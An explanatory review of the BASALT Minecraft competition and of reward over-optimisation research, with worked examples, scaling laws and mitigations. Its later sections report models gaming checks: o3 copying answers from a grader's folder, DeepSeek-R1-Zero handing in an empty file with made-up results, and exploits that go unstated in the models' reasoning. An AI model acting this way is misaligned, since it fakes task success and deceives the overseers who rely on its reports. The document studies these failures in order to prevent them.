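Teams had made very little progress on the animal pen, where the best agent was 2.18 behind. They had done no better on the house, except for GoUp, which used a scripted builder. No other team scored above 0.04 on that task. Four years later, Mirror could make some acceptable waterfalls without scripts, but it failed every time it tried to build a pen or a house.

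### Human feedback or engineering by hand?

The organisers hoped to encourage methods that learn from human feedback. They counted demonstrations as feedback, and by that definition every leading entry used it. But none of the top teams in 2021 had people judge or correct the agent while it trained, although the rules allowed ten hours of such help. The published descriptions of the top three entries in 2022 don't mention any either.

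Both winners relied on people in another way, with programmers dividing the tasks into steps and somebody labelling tens of thousands of images. The labels could be used to train a network to recognise a cave, but they didn't show whether an agent had done its task well, so that knowledge had to come from the programmers' rules.

KAIROS's results allow a rough comparison of the approaches. The team won in 2021 with hand-written rules, then switched in 2022 to learning from both demonstrations and human preferences and came ninth among the eleven listed teams, about level with the cloning baseline. KABasalt, which also aimed to learn a reward from preferences, did about the same.

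Preferences may still be useful for fuzzy tasks. The teams had only four months, and KABasalt spent much of its effort getting incompatible software to work together. When the organisers retrained the finalists' agents, they allowed four days on one graphics processor and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks combined. Judges in the final evaluation took about five minutes to make each comparison and explain it in writing. At that speed, ten hours allows about 117 comparisons, or 29 per task, while Christiano and colleagues used 700 for each of their much simpler robot tasks. Short clips would allow more comparisons in the same time.

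The results show that a team can program an agent to build a recognisable house without being able to write a reward for one. GoUp's scripts only had to produce one kind of house that judges would accept, whereas a reward function has to rank every structure an agent might build. However, GoUp's building scripts are useless for the next task. Team obsidian's method was more general and needed only small changes between tasks, but it made no real progress on the house.

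#### The leaderboard as a proxy

The organisers also had trouble specifying what they wanted. According to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, teams in such competitions can usually place highly without following the organisers' intent. Strict rules can prevent this, as in the MineRL diamond competitions, but someone then has to enforce them and keep explaining what they allow.

BASALT's organisers instead allowed nearly any method and gave separate prizes for research. Advisers read a description of each approach and watched its agent. They tended to prefer ambitious ideas, even when the scores were low. Each adviser chose one team for a prize. UniTeam and KABasalt received two votes each and KAIROS one, so three of the five votes went to teams that had scored no better than the baseline. The organisers recommend that later competitions supply a variety of example methods,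 so that teams have working versions of the kind of approach the competition is meant to promote.

The lack of a reward function also made development harder. Shah and colleagues list this as one likely reason BASALT attracted fewer submissions in 2021 than its sister competition on mining a diamond, which had 1,190. Teams on the diamond task could change their program, run it overnight and look at the score, while BASALT teams had to watch videos or rely on a public leaderboard, where volunteers and other contestants compared agents. The leaderboard had too few comparisons, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. The organisers advised their successors to fix or remove the leaderboard and to allow at least three months for the final evaluation.

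### What the judges could and could not establish

Human judges let the organisers score a task described in only a few sentences. The judges also made rule disputes rare, since any way of doing the task counted as progress. But judging was expensive, and the organisers spent $14,849 on the 2022 evaluation, or about $870 for each of the 17 agents. The 65 judges had to pass a short quiz about Minecraft and explain every choice in at least 100 characters. The organisers discarded 417 answers, about 12 percent, mostly because the explanations were copied or irrelevant.

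Judges were often undecided, calling a draw in 80 percent of comparisons in 2021. In 2022 the rate was 28 percent for the cave, 31 percent for the waterfall and 44 percent for each village task. The organisers take the drop as a sign that the new setup worked better, but note that they had also switched from a small group of contractors to an online marketplace. The two humans and the random agent probably lowered the rate too, because they made some comparisons easy. Draw rates don't show how often two judges of the same pair made different choices, and neither retrospective reports that figure.

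A draw also doesn't show whether both agents did well or badly. Two agents that stood still for twelve minutes should draw, and so should two that built equally good houses. TrueSkill treats both cases alike because it only estimates which agent is better, so the judges' form also included factual questions, such as whether the player created a waterfall.

One of these questions was whether the player had harmed the village. *BEDD* predicts that a random agent will do badly on every question except this one. An agent that achieves nothing usually does little damage, so a good score for avoiding harm is informative only if the agent also did its task.

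Judges also can't fully answer this question from the videos, which show only what the agent was looking at. If the agent leaves a gate open and walks away, a judge won't see the cow get out. The tour at the end of the house task shows the new house but not the neighbours' farms. If the organisers have access to the game's data, a program could compare the village's blocks before and after the task and catch some of the damage that judges miss.

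Judges may also give too much weight to things that don't matter. Shah and colleagues were not worried about this in the competition, because the teams' goal was to satisfy the judges, whatever the organisers cared about. They add that outside a competition, somebody would need to check that the judges' choices reflect what is valuable.

### A public dataset and later benchmarks

The organisers released their material as *BEDD* in 2023. One part contains 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, 361 hours in all, with every key press and mouse movement. The other contains 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 evaluation, with the videos, the judges' answers to the detailed questions and their written reasons. These comparisons cover 13 teams, the baseline, the random agent and the two humans. Both humans were researchers who helped create the dataset, so they knew the tasks unusually well,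 and an ordinary player might have scored lower.

Researchers can record a new agent on the same test worlds and have people compare the recordings with the stored videos, without paying to evaluate the older agents again. For a fair comparison, *BEDD* requires that the agent use only the picture on the screen, that nobody modify the game, and that people make the final judgement. Models trained on the stored comparisons could give quick estimates during development. *BEDD* warns that researchers may fit their methods too closely to these four tasks and mistake that for progress.

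Newer benchmarks combine human or model judgement with programmed checks. *MineExplorer* (2026) tests how agents explore Minecraft and scores them by rules. To check whether the rules were reliable, people watched videos of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 playing, marked which steps of each task it had completed, and checked the task for missing steps. This approach works because the tasks, like mining a diamond but unlike building a village house, can be broken down into milestones.

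*Frontier3DBench* (November 2026) is closer to the house problem. It tests agents that write code to create objects, scenes and 3D worlds, and one of its tasks is in Minecraft. A model scores the appearance of each world on six criteria, including materials, composition and style. The model's input doesn't identify the agent, and the evaluation software renders the views independently, so an agent can't hide a missing back wall by choosing the camera angle. Programs test physical properties, such as whether structures connect to the ground and whether a character can walk around.

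Designers still have to choose the weights for these physical tests by hand, as with the points for a log or an iron pickaxe. *Frontier3DBench* gives 25 percent to support from the ground, 25 percent to objects not passing through each other, 30 percent to walkability and 20 percent to a sensible layout.

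## Does stronger optimisation make a flawed reward worse, and what limits the harm?

A hand-weighted score can rank existing agents sensibly and still be a poor training target, because training pushes an agent away from the ordinary behaviour where the score and the intended task agreed. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paper uses the term over-optimisation for training so hard on a proxy that true success goes down.

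### A score that rises while success falls

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts the village house many times and a judge scores each attempt from a single camera position. Unfinished houses make up 79 percent of attempts and score 1. Good houses make up 20 percent and score 2. The last 1 percent are grand front walls with nothing behind them, and they score 3. The correlation between score and success is 0.89, so a designer who checked the judge on a few dozen recordings would probably be satisfied.

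Now suppose a program takes $n$ attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-$n$ sampling, and it is about the simplest form of optimisation there is. The program keeps a good house if the $n$ attempts include no front wall and at least one good house, which has probability

$$P(\text{good}) = 0.99^n - 0.79^n$$

| Attempts | Unfinished | Good house | Front wall only | Average score |
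|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 1.22 |
| 4 | 39% | 57% | 4% | 1.65 |
| 14 | 4% | 83% | 13% | 2.09 |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 63% | 2.63 |
| 300 | 0% | 5% | 95% | 2.95 |

The score rises steadily down the table, but success peaks at 14 attempts. At 300 attempts, the program does worse than if it had kept the first attempt. The judge is the same throughout. At first, selection mostly replaces unfinished houses with good ones, but once the unfinished ones are gone, the score can rise further only if the program selects a front wall instead of a house.

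Random noise in the score would not make true quality fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then attempts that score 2 points above average are, on average, 1 point better than average. Half of the apparent gain is error, but a higher score still means a better house on average. Gao and colleagues point out that a fall in true quality needs another kind of error, and they mainly blame behaviour unlike anything the judge was fitted to. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a flawed reward as a weighted mix of what people accept and a feature that was merely correlated with it in the data. It gives an example in which training on such a reward lowers the rate of acceptable results, even though the reward had predicted acceptance well.

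### More capable agents on flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulators covering road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of many sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

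In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was average speed. Small networks merged the car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car made no progress.

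As networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five cases it fell suddenly, because beyond a certain size the agents switched to a different strategy. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues also tested more training, finer control and better information, in only one simulator, and each lowered the true reward. The proxy and the true reward usually remained positively correlated, even in agents that exploited the difference between them.

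The team deliberately chose flawed proxies, so the five out of nine doesn't show how often real designers go wrong. One of the five failures is also debatable. In the insulin simulator, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk further but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because the team took the cost of treatment as the true reward.

### How far can training push a learned reward?

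Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a language model in their place. They had this "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, pick the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against the proxy and checked them with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one, the same quantity that appears in VPT's penalty. With $d$ for its square root, the gold score followed these curves:

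$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The divergence for $n$ samples is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. So if the gold score for some proxy peaked at ten samples, the formula implies that about 740 would cancel the whole gain. The team fitted the best-of-$n$ curve on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

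Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than guessing. That threshold is specific to these language models, since Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with far fewer comparisons.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. The reinforcement learning curve above also fitted the results for these methods. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

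How much optimisation a given amount of data can support remained unclear until recently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a rule for the achievable gain in true reward:

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the designer allows. They tested its dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. If the data are the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so raises the gain by only about 41 percent. The allowed divergence should grow just as slowly. Beyond that point, further optimisation has no more information about people's wishes to draw on and may start to exploit the proxy's errors.

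All these experiments used another model's score or verdict as the "truth", so they measure how a proxy departs from that model. They don't measure any further gap between whoever or whatever judges the behaviour and what people actually want, such as the one exposed when the robot hand fooled its human judges.

### Do models that understand the task still exploit the check?

The agent that steered the boat in circles in a lagoon had no concept of a race, but a language model can read the rules and might therefore do what they obviously mean. Two benchmarks from May 2026 tested this on finished models, without training them on the tasks.

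*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. Each job had an honest solution and some shortcuts. When o3 was asked to extract certain identifiers from a large log file, it found a folder of the grader's data and copied the answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was asked to train and evaluate a small statistical model. It read the program that would check its submission, saw that this program never opened the model file, and handed in an empty file with made-up results.

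Two DeepSeek models built on the same base provide the most informative comparison. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from the base by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). Because all of their later training differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o took shortcuts in 0.9 percent of cases, while o3, which had much more reinforcement learning for reasoning, did so in 11.8 percent.

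When Thaman made the honest work harder but left the shortcuts alone, all 13 models took the shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. The rate also jumped in chains of five or more steps, and the fifth step is the first whose result the model can't check for itself.

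In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, so that a program could detect every use. They gave the model access to a file system containing a file with the solution, or the game's source code with a bug. For example, Wordle's code completed guesses that were too short with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, the model could find its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent would read.

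Across three games, 12 models used an exploit in 17.2 percent of runs, averaged over the four kinds of exploit. The rates ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models used planted bugs most often, at 34.8 percent, and tampered with the opponent's text least often, at 3.8 percent.

Some of this is hard to call cheating. The instructions mention the file system and do not forbid looking around in it, and Roth and colleagues accept that a model may open a file out of curiosity. But when they explicitly ruled out hacks and unintended behaviour, all five models they tested this way exploited less, though the rate did not drop to zero. The written reasoning is even harder to explain as a misunderstanding. On the Tower of Hanoi, o3 wrote, "I can cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily." Gemini 3.1 Pro once rejected the short-word trick in Wordle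 because it broke the rules, then went on looking for where the program stored the secret word.

So understanding the intended task is not enough to prevent exploits, at least for these models. Thaman found that 72 percent of exploits came with a stated reason, usually that the shortcut was efficient or that time was short. Someone monitoring the reasoning would have missed the other 28 percent.

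### Cases where better agents behaved better

More capability doesn't always mean more exploitation. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's ordinary score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards went up, though some agents found a bug that kept the plane from moving. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against the same proxy. The larger model gained less from this training, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true score was nearly the same.

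Among the models that Roth and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the most games honestly and had one of the lowest exploit rates. Gemma 4 had a similar exploit rate but won the fewest games honestly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on Thaman's standard tasks and still succeeded more than 86 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning was also part of both models' later training, so what a model learns to do with a shortcut seems to matter more than whether it had such training.

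Minecraft provides the clearest case of a better starting policy limiting the harm, since agents that began from VPT's early-game model avoided phantom crafting. Dharna and colleagues expect that a skilled agent would drop the trick even if it rediscovered it, but they infer this from how the rewards add up, and nobody has reported seeing an agent drop it.

In Riverraid and with the early-game model, doing the task properly earned more of the proxy reward than the exploit did, and the agent was skilled enough to do it. In such cases, more training should help. When the exploit earns more, as it did for the car on the slip road, more skill makes the outcome worse.

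### Six ways to limit the harm

#### Staying near a reference policy

If a proxy is reliable for ordinary behaviour, designers can penalise the agent for leaving it, as VPT's KL penalty does.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the idea a firmer basis. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking, in their definition, means that training on the proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy already earned. This is much less strict than asking whether any two policies exist that the rewards rank differently. They then prove that

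$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the improvement over the reference policy, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. The last term, $\chi^2$ (chi-squared), measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy.

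In the invented house example, $r$ is 0.89. For the best of 4 attempts, the formula guarantees a success rate of at least 44 percent, and the actual rate is 57 percent. For the best of 300, it guarantees only 5 percent, which is far below the 20 percent success rate of a single attempt, so a cautious designer would stop well before 300 attempts.

The choice of distance matters partly because $\chi^2$ rises much more than KL divergence when a policy does things the reference policy almost never did. In the example, as the number of attempts grows from 14 to 300 and front walls become the most common result, KL divergence rises from 1.4 to 4.3, while $\chi^2$ rises from 4.2 to 89.

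Second, Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far an agent departs from a reference player by comparing the situations it reaches as well as the actions it picks. VPT's penalty compares only the actions, and small differences in actions can add up. Suppose a reference player digs downwards on 1 percent of steps and the trained agent on 2 percent. The KL divergence is only about 0.004 per step, but after 1,000 steps the agent is 20 blocks down instead of 10, perhaps among lava and monsters that the reference player never met.

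They tested both ideas in five settings, three of them based on the simulators that Pan and colleagues used. In a small garden world, the proxy also rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes looked watered. The table shows the true reward, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Garden | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
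| Reference policy, no training on the proxy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

The two ways of measuring distance are equivalent for the language model, because it gives a single answer. The new penalty did better in the other tests, and for insulin it produced a large improvement where there was otherwise none. In the pandemic simulator, all the penalised agents did far worse than an agent trained on the true reward.

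The method needs an extra network to estimate the distance, and a reference policy worth staying near. For the village house, the only such policies are people and GoUp's scripts. The figures in the table use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding that strength requires the true reward. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not increase the true reward at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

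#### Stopping early

In that experiment, the penalty had the same effect as ending the training sooner. Stopping early takes no extra work, and in the house example stopping at 14 attempts would be ideal. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy was still rising at that point. The StarCraft agents' return also rose while their win rate fell, and the shifts in the traffic simulator were so sudden that there would have been little warning.

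Stopping early can also discard the best agent. The VPT agent that eventually mined diamonds was at first behind one that had learned from house-building.

#### Capping payments

Capping the reward removes the incentive to go to extremes. If the judge of the invented houses gave at most 2 points, front walls would only tie with good houses. If the program broke ties at random, it would keep a good house in 58 percent of cases with 4 attempts and 92 percent with 14. With more attempts, the success rate would level off at about 95 percent instead of falling sharply, because there are 20 good houses for every front wall.

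That calculation relies on front walls being rare. Reinforcement learning can change how rare they are, and a discounted reward still favours a wall if it is quicker to build. Caps also remove the incentive to repeat something good, such as Dreamer finding a second diamond. And they don't help if the exploit fits under the cap, as when a single phantom crafting table earned the full point. Many of the Minecraft rewards have caps, but apparently no team has compared the same reward with and without one. The closest evidence is Peter Whidden's Pokémon agent, which left the animated flowers after he made the novelty reward harder to earn.

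#### Combining several rewards

A second judge who sees the house from behind would catch the front walls. Suppose the program uses the lower of the two scores, and the second judge misses half of the walls. The success rate is then 61 percent instead of 37 at 100 attempts, but below 1 percent at 1,000. The second judge delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. If both judges miss the same walls, adding the second has no benefit.

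Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which groups of reward models reduced over-optimisation. This requires training and running several models, and Gao and colleagues suspect that different reward models have much in common, presumably including some of their mistakes. Adding rewards together can even create an exploit. The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle needed both of its rewards to discover its exploit.

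#### Repairing the environment

Thaman reran the benchmark with four repairs. The share of cases in which models took shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks they completed hardly changed (83.2 percent before and 82.8 percent after).

| Repair | Rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
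| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Protected grader with strict formats | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

These repairs made shortcuts harder to take, without requiring a better definition of the task. That added difficulty seems to discourage models even when it doesn't stop them. In Roth and colleagues' Wordle test, two models always read the solution file when the instructions gave its location, but never when they would have had to look for it.

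Repairs work best against exploits that somebody has already seen. After OpenAI's researchers put walls around their hide-and-seek world, the hiders learned to push ramps through the wall at a corner, where the seekers couldn't get them back. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a system where one language model wrote programming puzzles and another sorted them by the skills they required. The first began adding code comments that listed skills the puzzle didn't need, and the second misclassified the puzzles as a result. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments before sorting. Thaman expects such repairs to help less as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

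#### Keeping a measure that nobody trains on

Designers can add a second measure of success, like the record of wins in StarCraft. They can use human judges, hidden tests or another reward model, as long as the measure isn't used in training. For a fuzzy task this means paying human judges, and BASALT's organisers spent about $870 per agent.

A separate measure of results can still miss how the agent got them. The o3 run that copied its answers from the grader's folder passed the hidden test because the answers were right. The copying showed up only in the log of opened files. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far their actions differed from a trusted policy's. Each of their three detectors did well on some tasks, but on at least one task it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60 percent of the time, compared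 with 50 percent for random guessing.

The held-back measure also has to stay out of training permanently. Laidlaw and colleagues left one cell of their table empty because the language model that served as their true reward could be exploited once they trained on it. A designer who uses the measure only to choose among many trained agents is still selecting on it, like the program that keeps the best of $n$ houses. With enough candidates, the measure's errors will start to determine which agent is chosen.
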